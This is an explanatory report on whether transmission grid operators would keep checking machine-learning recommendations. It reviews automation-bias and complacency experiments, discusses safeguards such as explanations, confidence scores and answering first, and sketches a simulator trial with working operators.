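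A second tool, still in development in August 2025, is meant to help the staff who check market results find errors behind unusual prices. Help for operators in an emergency, such as a language model that recommends cutting off customers, was only a possible future use. ERCOT blames slow adoption on poor data, security rules, a shortage of trained staff and the difficulty of explaining a model's results.

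Newer sources discuss language models. NLR's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* presents a version of its model that companies could run on their own premises, in the control room. Khuhro described a 2026 panel that featured field experience from several organisations, including California's grid operator, CAISO, but Khuhro's article is a vendor's and so is weak evidence of how widely operators use such tools.

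ERCOT's paper reports no study of how operators use its forecasts. PNNL's pilot tested recommended actions in a simulator, so it does not show how operators use forecasts in daily work. This is worth studying because an operator may delay a precaution when a model predicts that the batteries will last until evening. ERCOT could start with its own records by comparing every forecast with what happened, picking out the days with the largest errors and checking how soon operators changed their plans on those days.

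## Would operators stop checking machine-learning recommendations?

Operators have to catch the mistakes that ACAT and GridOptions make. The trials do not show whether operators would keep looking for mistakes once a tool had been right for months, because PNNL's engineer soon came to distrust ACAT and TenneT's evaluation included no bad advice. In a white paper of November 2024, NERC predicts that operators will check less and less, until they approve recommendations just by pressing a button. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction in a transmission control room. It is inferred from other fields, mainly from experiments with students and pilots and from one disputed study of nuclear crews.

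### Four problems and two kinds of error

Suppose a machine-learning tool monitors the lines between Seattle and Renton and recommends a remedy whenever one more loss would cause an overload. After the tool has gone six months without a mistake, the operator becomes complacent and checks the line flows less often. Then the tool recommends raising a power station's output. The operator shows automation bias by doing so without opening the RTCA display, which would have shown a new overload elsewhere.

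Loss of skill takes longer to develop. After several years of accepting the tool's remedies, an operator may struggle to work one out when the tool is down for repair. An operator who is "out of the loop" may still have the skill but has not followed recent events. If the tool fails at three in the afternoon, this operator has to find out which generators have changed output since noon, and why, before deciding what to do. Regular practice would help with the loss of skill, but an operator who had not followed events would still need to catch up on them.

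Researchers also distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool missed it. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003, when their alarm software failed. An operator who relied on ACAT to find dangers could do the same after the loss of a generator, which ACAT's training did not cover. Checking every recommendation protects against errors of commission but not errors of omission, because a missed problem produces no recommendation to check.

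### An aid that was usually right

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error in simulated flying. Skitka reported one of their experiments to NASA in *Automation*. In it, 80 undergraduates steered a symbol with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever they passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

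The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | n/a |
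| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, giving about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. If each of those six extra errors had done twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good. A company therefore cannot judge a recommendation tool by its average accuracy alone, because a few accepted errors could outweigh many small improvements.

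The students in Skitka's study underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations for the bias, mental shortcuts and too much trust. Skitka's result fits the mental shortcuts explanation better, since people who underrated the aid still followed it. An operator who says a model is unreliable may therefore still not be checking it.

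The task differed from grid control in ways that probably increased the errors. A gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, so students had little time to compare it with the aid, and a wrong response had no consequences for them. An operator trying to prevent an overload often has several minutes and a strong reason to respond correctly.

### How soon does monitoring get worse?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes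 for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose software's reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, whether reliability was constant or changing.

Competing tasks therefore seem to matter a great deal. TenneT's senior operators compare strategies the evening before, when they can usually give the task their full attention. An operator who receives a recommendation during a storm, with alarms arriving and an RC on the phone, is working in conditions much closer to those that produced complacency.

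### Checking without noticing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a task more like control-room work. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until something broke. A student then had to find the cause, order a repair and control the affected part by hand until the repair was finished, while also recording carbon dioxide levels and answering a communication check.

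One group of 14 students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 had software that diagnosed each fault. In one of these three groups, the software also listed what to do, and in another, it carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. All the students had passed a test on the system, and the researchers had warned those with software to check its diagnoses.

The software first gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, raising the share of correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students working alone. It then gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) accepted it. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 found the right cause.

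The students kept checking the diagnoses throughout the two hours. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they continued to open about 93% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to reject it. Students who rejected it spent longer on each reading than before, presumably because they saw that something did not fit. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual.

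A second experiment, using the version of the software that carried out repairs, tested whether 88 engineering students had taken in what they looked at. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the contradictory information correctly. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the reading on the screen was much lower. Only one student had understood the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

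This is a problem for measuring checking by recording which displays operators open, as PNNL plans to do in its training study. Such a log would show whether an operator opened RTCA after receiving a recommendation, but the four students who looked without noticing would have scored perfectly. SAGAT-style questions would distinguish them from operators who noticed.

The second experiment also tested the effect of experience. Some students had received five correct diagnoses over half an hour before the final wrong one, and others had received 20 over two hours. Half of each group had also seen the software fail once at the start.

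| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong one. The earlier failure reduced acceptance from 20% to 4.5%. Trust then took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and students kept checking more thoroughly even after it had.

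These results are evidence against a rapid decline in checking, although two hours of testing is weak evidence about years of work. They seem to conflict with the findings of Parasuraman and colleagues, who saw a decline within 20 minutes. A difference between the tasks may explain this: an alarm and a diagnosis prompted students to check in the life-support simulation, while people in the flight simulation had to keep looking for problems that the software had not announced. If so, operators may continue to check the recommendations they receive but pay less attention to dangers that the tool has missed.

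The effort of checking matters too. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 98% of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, but 91% when they also had to adjust the system and observe its response. Students whose software carried out repairs skipped more of these harder steps than the other groups did. Checking a grid recommendation properly can mean running a study of the proposed change and the losses that might follow it. Operators are more likely to skip such a study than a glance at a line's loading, particularly if the recommendation looks familiar.

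### How a more accurate tool could let more errors through

An invented example shows why a decline in checking could matter even if the tool improves. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of wrong recommendations. If operators choose which ones to check without knowing which are wrong, then:

Errors let through = wrong recommendations × (1 − share checked × share of errors a check catches)

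If operators check 90% of the recommendations, they let through 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8 errors. If a new version halves the number of wrong recommendations, but operators come to trust it and check only 30%, they let through 5 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 3.8 errors, about a third more than before.

| Wrong recommendations | Share checked | Errors a check catches | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
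| 10 | 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 55% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 30% | 80% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 3.2 |

With the new version, operators can reduce their checking to 55% before they lose the benefit of its greater accuracy. If the tool improved until fewer than 2.8 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, fewer errors would get through than with the original, even if nobody checked anything. Checking less can therefore be reasonable, since each check takes time that an operator could spend on something else. It is a mistake when the tool's accuracy has not risen enough to compensate, or when the remaining errors are the most dangerous ones.

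The last row covers the case of the students who looked but did not notice. In this case, operators check recommendations as often as before but catch only half as many of the errors in those they check. The improved tool again does worse than the original.

The 80% is also unlikely to apply equally to all errors. With correct data, RTCA would show that a recommendation overloads a line. But an error in the grid model, such as a wrong switch position, could affect both the recommendation and RTCA, so the check would miss the problem.

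The example leaves out errors of omission, which a company would have to count separately by looking for problems that the tool never reported.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how well people cope when an automated tool stops working. They gave participants automated advice on a planning task and then withdrew it. They linked the resulting difficulties to a loss of situation awareness and manual skill. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants took longer to decide without the advice, and the group whose "expert system" had acted with their consent slowed down most.

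Manzey and colleagues looked for the same effect by removing the software for the last part of the first experiment. Students whose software had carried out repairs were then slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within its range than they had been at the start. The other two groups with software improved with practice. None of these groups became worse at diagnosis, although the software had diagnosed faults for all of them. Perhaps checking the diagnoses kept them in practice. If so, an operator who accepts remedies without working through them would lose both a safeguard and the practice needed to manage without the tool.

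Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Software has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a task, or if it chooses and carries out actions as well as analysing information. In the pooled results, higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

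The meta-analysis suggested that the trade-off was sharpest when software went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. An ML recommendation takes that step, unlike a forecast of the kind ERCOT uses. But the evidence on failures at this step appears to come from only two of the 18 experiments, both by members of the same research group, and most participants across all 18 were students.

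Other evidence on this boundary is mixed. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots made worse decisions with wrong information from aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in their own experiment. Students accepted the wrong diagnosis in 43% of cases when the software only diagnosed faults, 50% when it also listed actions and 36% when it carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

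More automation does not always reduce situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found higher situation awareness and lower workload when software chose among the options. People recovered less well from a failure when software had been carrying out the task. Operators who still phone the power station and arrange the switching themselves may therefore recover better from a failure than they would with a fully automatic system. The experiment also found that people and software did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

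### The dispute over nuclear crews

Results from professionals are more relevant to grid companies. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested for the lumberjack effect, in which more automation reduces workload but worsens performance after a failure. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Neither expected change appeared, and the crews' situation awareness rose as the software did more. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

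Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. The software guided crews through a procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system. A valve failed to close, but the software worked throughout. A working aid could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show what the crew would do if the aid's instructions were wrong.

They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important instead of what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern, as they reported more signs of being out of the loop when automation increased.

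Wickens and colleagues are right on the question of wrong advice, because the crews never received any. The study is still a reason not to assume that professionals lose awareness whenever software does more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another critic, doubt that experimental data can reliably predict performance in any reasonably complex system. If they are right, a grid company cannot assume either that its operators will make the students' mistakes or that they will avoid them.

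There is little evidence on this question from electricity grids. A CIGRÉ working group warned in 2024 that less human oversight could lead to "a diminished understanding of the operational impact of AI-driven outcomes". This is the professional judgement of people who know control rooms rather than an experimental result.

### Would grid operators do better than students?

Unlike most of the people in these experiments, grid operators are trained, sceptical and accountable for their actions. Each of these differences should help keep them checking recommendations, but probably less than a company would hope.

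Training gives operators the knowledge to recognise bad advice. An operator who knows that a recommended power station is on the wrong side of an overloaded line will reject the recommendation at once. But Sarter and Schroeder's pilots were trained too. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission.

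PNNL's engineer was often too sceptical to follow ACAT, but operators would have far less reason to doubt a tool that usually gave clear, sensible advice. People can also doubt an aid and follow it anyway, as Skitka's students did. RTCA's false warnings cause distrust, but that distrust would not prevent errors of omission.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested the effect of accountability on pilots in simulated airline-style flights where the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link in a later analysis, and it may only reflect that careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Grid operators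 who work under NERC's standards might be as careful as these pilots, but a formal rule making them responsible for every recommendation they accept would not guarantee that.

A colleague's check may also help less than expected. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions from the automation and to miss events it had not reported. Two operators at neighbouring desks may each assume the other has checked. The RC's review of a plan is a more independent check if the RC runs its own study and does not rely on the same recommendation.

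Operators have a safeguard that the students lacked, because a new overload caused by a bad recommendation should appear in the next RTCA run even if the operator did not check beforehand. This protects against many errors of commission, as long as RTCA has the right data and the operator still reads the list. It would help less with actions that are hard to reverse, such as cutting off customers unnecessarily.

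London's railway electricity operators seldom checked alarms that they expected from maintenance work, and transmission operators might be similarly tempted to accept advice from a tool that is usually right. Nobody has shown that they would do this with a machine-learning tool, but they are often busy and many recommendations would look routine.

Operators would also rarely discover a failure. Suppose an operator receives ten recommendations a shift, so that the 1,000 in the earlier example take 100 shifts. In that time, the operator would catch about seven errors with the original tool and 90% checking, but about one with the improved tool and 30% checking. The other errors might emerge later, but the operator's own checks would almost always confirm that the tool was right. One early failure was enough to keep Manzey's students checking carefully for two hours. It is not known whether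 discovering one failure in 100 shifts would keep an operator checking carefully.

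## What could keep operators checking, and what is the evidence for it?

Most proposals for keeping operators alert to a tool's mistakes give them something more to read, answer or practise. But in the same November 2024 white paper where it predicted approval at the press of a button, NERC pointed out that demanding more verification from operators while giving them new duties defeats the purpose of the tool. NERC also surveyed 47 industry respondents. A survey of that size can show what people in the industry think, but not whether a safeguard works.

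NERC does not appear to have published anything more detailed since. In August 2025 its website still listed the 2024 paper as its report on AI in real-time operations. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. Its analyst Dziho (2026) recommends "explainability and human review of AI recommendations" in *Artificial Intelligence*, but does not describe how a busy operator should carry out the review. According to AMPYX CYBER's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, federal auditors also raised AI tools in 2026, but as a question of who has access to protected systems.

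Cybersecurity agencies have given more specific advice. In December 2025 the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. They advise companies to train staff to check AI output against other sensors, keep a way to return to manual operation, and log what the AI receives and produces. They also warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load. The advice covers all kinds of industrial control, so a grid company still has to work out which measures suit a transmission control room.

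### Explanations

Explanations are the most popular safeguard. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which surveyed 110 experts, reports that the industry expects tools to explain their predictions so that operators can trust them. The hope is that an operator who sees the reason for a recommendation will notice when the reason is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that many researchers justified explainable AI with early studies in which people made better decisions when the AI gave explanations. A later review, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), found that explanations mostly improved the joint performance of people and AI no more than displaying the AI's accuracy or confidence did, and that they could make people more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong.

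Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both effects. They gave 257 medical students 15 cases each and asked them to choose one of five drugs. A language model that was right 73% of the time then advised them, with a written explanation for some students and without one for others. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the paper, give 4.3 and 4.6 points.)

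The net effect depends on how often the AI is right:

Net gain = 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points

Explanations therefore helped overall. If the same effects applied to a grid tool that was right 99% of the time, explanations would produce about 127 more correct decisions for each additional mistake. That would be worthwhile if all decisions mattered equally, but not if the additional mistake started a cascade and the correct decisions only saved some fuel.

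The effect of explanations also varied among students, in a way that matters for experienced operators. Capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations but lost 12.4 when the AI was wrong. If the 3.6 refers to correct advice, as the paper's ratio of benefit to harm implies, these students did slightly worse overall with explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people take fluency as a sign of accuracy, although a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. The students also became more certain after reading explanations of wrong advice.

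Two other studies suggest that written text is the problem. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of help. Text explanations led to over-reliance, but text and highlighting on the image complemented each other. In an experiment described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, AI recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, while adding a narrative made the evaluators more compliant without improving the results.

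Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations did reduce over-reliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, they ran five experiments in which 731 online workers solved mazes with an AI's help. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but written explanations, which took more effort to follow, did not. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the researchers think people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. Checking a marked route through a large maze is presumably much easier than finding one.

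On a grid, the nearest equivalent to a marked route is a diagram showing the loading of each affected line before and after the change, calculated by ordinary power-flow software. An operator can check that in seconds. A paragraph on why the change is sensible takes longer to read and offers less to check. But the diagram will still look convincing if the grid model behind it has a switch position wrong.

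### Confidence scores and warnings of unfamiliar conditions

A confidence score should help operators decide which recommendations to check when time is limited. The hypothetical tool described earlier makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and checks catch 80% of errors. Suppose the tool gives low confidence to 100 recommendations, including six of the wrong ones.

| What operators check | Number of checks | Errors let through |
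|---|---|---|
| 100 recommendations chosen at random | 100 | 9.2 |
| The 100 with low confidence | 100 | 5.2 |
| 900 recommendations chosen at random | 900 | 2.8 |

Using the score to choose which recommendations to check prevents four more errors than checking at random with the same effort. But if operators had been checking 90% of recommendations and now check only the doubtful ones, more errors get through than before, including all four in recommendations with high confidence scores. The score therefore works best when operators use it to decide which recommendations to check more thoroughly and still check the rest.

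People may also misread the score. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students shown probabilities and by 3.1 points for those given a single recommendation. Both figures measure the effect of adding an explanation, so they do not show that probabilities are harmful by themselves. The researchers had expected the probabilities to make students more cautious. They think the probabilities left students unsure and that students then relied on the explanation to choose.

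A tool can also warn operators when the present state of the grid is unlike the examples its model learned from. Such a warning would have suited ACAT, whose training covered one fixed network layout and no generator losses. A company could also set a limit beyond which the tool gives no recommendation. CISA and its partners similarly recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

Crews take lines out of service every day, so a strict warning of unfamiliar conditions could appear on most shifts, and operators would learn to ignore it. It would also miss errors in familiar conditions. If the model wrongly shows line 3 in service, the software would classify the grid as normal, and operators may take the lack of a warning as approval.

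### Several options instead of one

GridOptions, TenneT's planning tool, shows several strategies with evidence for and against each. An operator can simply accept a single recommendation, but needs some reason to choose one strategy over another. Viebahn and colleagues write that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their evaluation could not test the claim because it included no poor advice and no version with a single recommendation.

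The medical experiment is not a fair test either, because it changed the number of options and added probabilities at the same time, and the published example explanation mostly supports the AI's first choice. A fair test would give each option's weaknesses as much space as its strengths, and compare this format with a single recommendation in cases where the best-looking option is wrong.

Offering several options also has drawbacks. Experienced operators tend to consider one plausible action at a time, so choosing from a list is less familiar to them. They can manage to compare strategies the evening before, but an operator with an overloaded line and a ringing phone may take whichever option comes first. Several options also don't help if they all depend on the same wrong forecast. For example, the undeclared 70 megawatts at TenneT would have been missing from every strategy.

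### Asking for the operator's answer first

Operators who have to decide what they would do before seeing the tool's recommendation have a reason to investigate when the two differ, and they keep practising the skill the tool might otherwise replace. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Among their 199 participants, those who had to think first relied less on wrong advice than those who received ordinary explanations. However, participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so operators might well resist them.

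Answering first does not remove the problem. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, every student divided 100 points among the five drugs before seeing any advice. Those who then received wrong advice with an explanation still revised their answers as though the AI were right about 79% of the time, rather than 73%. No group saw the advice before answering, so the experiment cannot show how much worse the students would have done that way.

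The main drawback of having operators enter their own answer before they see the recommendation is the time it takes. PNNL's engineer needed about eight minutes to solve a scenario without ACAT. At that rate, working out ten answers a shift would take about 80 minutes, or 11% of a 12-hour shift, and would cancel most of the time the tool saves. Operators under pressure would probably enter a token answer to get to the recommendation.

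A shorter question would be more practical. Before the tool displays its advice, it could ask the operator to select the most dangerous next loss on the diagram. An operator who has been following the grid should be able to answer in seconds, so a wrong or slow answer would suggest that they have not. The tool could ask for a full plan only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as cutting off customers, and skip the question when there is no time. It should also ask occasionally when it has no recommendation, because otherwise operators could infer from the question that the tool has found a problem.

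### Training with wrong advice and practice without the tool

Operators may go for months without noticing a mistake by a tool in live use, but an instructor can show them several in one afternoon. The best evidence for doing this comes from Manzey's life-support experiment, in which students were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if the tool had already failed once early on. How often operators would need a reminder over years of work is unknown.

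The exercises need to include dangers the tool does not report, because the training that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested did not reduce errors of omission. An instructor could disable part of the tool, simulate a loss that it then fails to report, and see which operators notice. Some of the tool's wrong recommendations should also pass an RTCA check because both use the same wrong input, so that operators learn when to phone a field crew or a neighbouring control room.

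Simulator days take operators off the desk, and a badly designed exercise could do harm. If half the recommendations were wrong, operators might conclude that the tool is useless and ignore it at work. They might also decide that wrong advice happens only in simulators. They would find it harder to dismiss a replay of errors that the company's own tool had made.

Practice without the tool has a different purpose, which is to preserve operators' skill in finding a remedy. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Some of Manzey's students showed a slight loss of skill after two hours.

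Quiet shifts are a good time to practise, since the operator has spare attention and the work may relieve boredom. The tool could hide its remedy for a minor problem until the operator has found their own, and a colleague could reveal it at once if the grid deteriorates. Because quiet shifts offer practice only on easy problems, operators also need to practise handling a storm without the tool, in a simulator.

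### Logging accepted and rejected advice

Automatic logging takes no effort from operators. CISA and its partners recommend recording inputs, outputs and times, and labelling the AI's entries separately from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then reconstruct what the operator saw.

If operators accept 98% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the operators may have stopped checking. Logging whether they opened real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) before deciding would help distinguish the two, although some of the students Manzey tested opened the right readings without noticing what they contained.

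A log of advice also leaves out the problems the tool missed. Dziho's presentation includes a small teaching model that predicts which points on a local distribution network are at risk of voltage trouble. It flagged 18 points, 16 of them correctly, so a log of its warnings would make it look 89% accurate. But it missed five of the 21 points that were at risk, and engineers would have to look for those in the record of actual violations.

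Managers could easily make the log counterproductive. If operators have to justify each rejection but not each acceptance, accepting becomes easier. In PNNL's 2009 experiment, managers' questions had a similar effect on one participant, who avoided starting a gas turbine.

A better use of the log would be to show operators the errors they missed. Engineers could recalculate each accepted recommendation a day later, with corrected switch positions and measured flows, and discuss any errors at a shift meeting. In the earlier example of the improved tool with 30% checking, operators could learn of the nearly four errors per 100 shifts that they let through. Nobody appears to have tested whether such feedback keeps people checking, but it would show them the tool's failures without deliberately introducing wrong advice on a live grid.

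### A trial with working operators

None of this evidence comes from transmission operators who received wrong advice from a tool they had used for weeks. A trial would have to use a simulator, because no company could deliberately give bad recommendations to the people running its grid. It could compare operators with no tool, operators with recommendations, and operators who must select the most dangerous next loss before seeing the recommendations. Testing any other safeguard would require another group.

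Small trials cannot show what keeps operators checking. If five operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all reject it, the true share of operators who would accept it could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Comparing operators with and without the safeguard takes many more observations. If operators catch 60% of wrong recommendations without the safeguard and 80% with it, a trial needs about 80 wrong recommendations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, each group would need about 8,000 recommendations, or 800 shifts at ten recommendations a shift.

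Giving each operator many wrong recommendations helps only up to a point, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's responses are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If each operator receives *m* wrong recommendations:

Operators per group = 80 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ] ÷ *m*

The table assumes that ρ is 0.2.

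| Wrong recommendations per operator | Operators needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 8 | 24 |
| 20 | 20 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

A handful of operators would not be enough, even if each saw an unlimited number of errors. Eight errors per operator is a reasonable compromise, and three groups of 24 would require 72 operators from several companies. If 4% of the tool's recommendations were wrong, each operator using it would need to see 200 recommendations to encounter eight errors. They could see ten in each of 20 four-hour sessions over ten weeks.

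The sessions should be as busy as real work. FirstEnergy's desk was in alarm flood about a quarter of the time, so the simulated desk should be too, with staff playing the RC, neighbours and field crews by phone. The researchers should spread wrong recommendations over calm and busy periods. Half of the operators with the tool should get no wrong advice until the sixth week, so that the researchers can test whether a long run of good advice weakens checking. The sessions should also include dangers for which the tool makes no recommendation.

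The main result would be the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch, along with the share of good ones they reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. SAGAT-style questions at unpredictable pauses would test whether operators had taken in the readings they opened. The six NASA-TLX ratings, late responses to alarms and missed phone calls would show how much the safeguard added to operators' workload and interfered with their other tasks. In an eleventh week, the researchers would run two more sessions, withdrawing the tool without warning, and compare both groups that had used it with the group that had not.

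PNNL's simulated control room has 16 consoles, according to Wenskovitch and colleagues. If each participant needed two, as PNNL's engineer did, eight operators could take part at once and the trial would last 99 weeks. The shared testbed that several national laboratories are considering could shorten the trial, and portable simulators would let operators take part without spending eleven weeks away from home.

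Operators in such a trial would probably check more carefully than at work, because they would expect tests and because 4% is a high error rate. If they still accepted many of the wrong recommendations, a company could expect at least as large a share to be accepted in its own control room. If they caught nearly all of them, the company would know that its operators can keep checking carefully for ten weeks, but not that they would still do so after several years.
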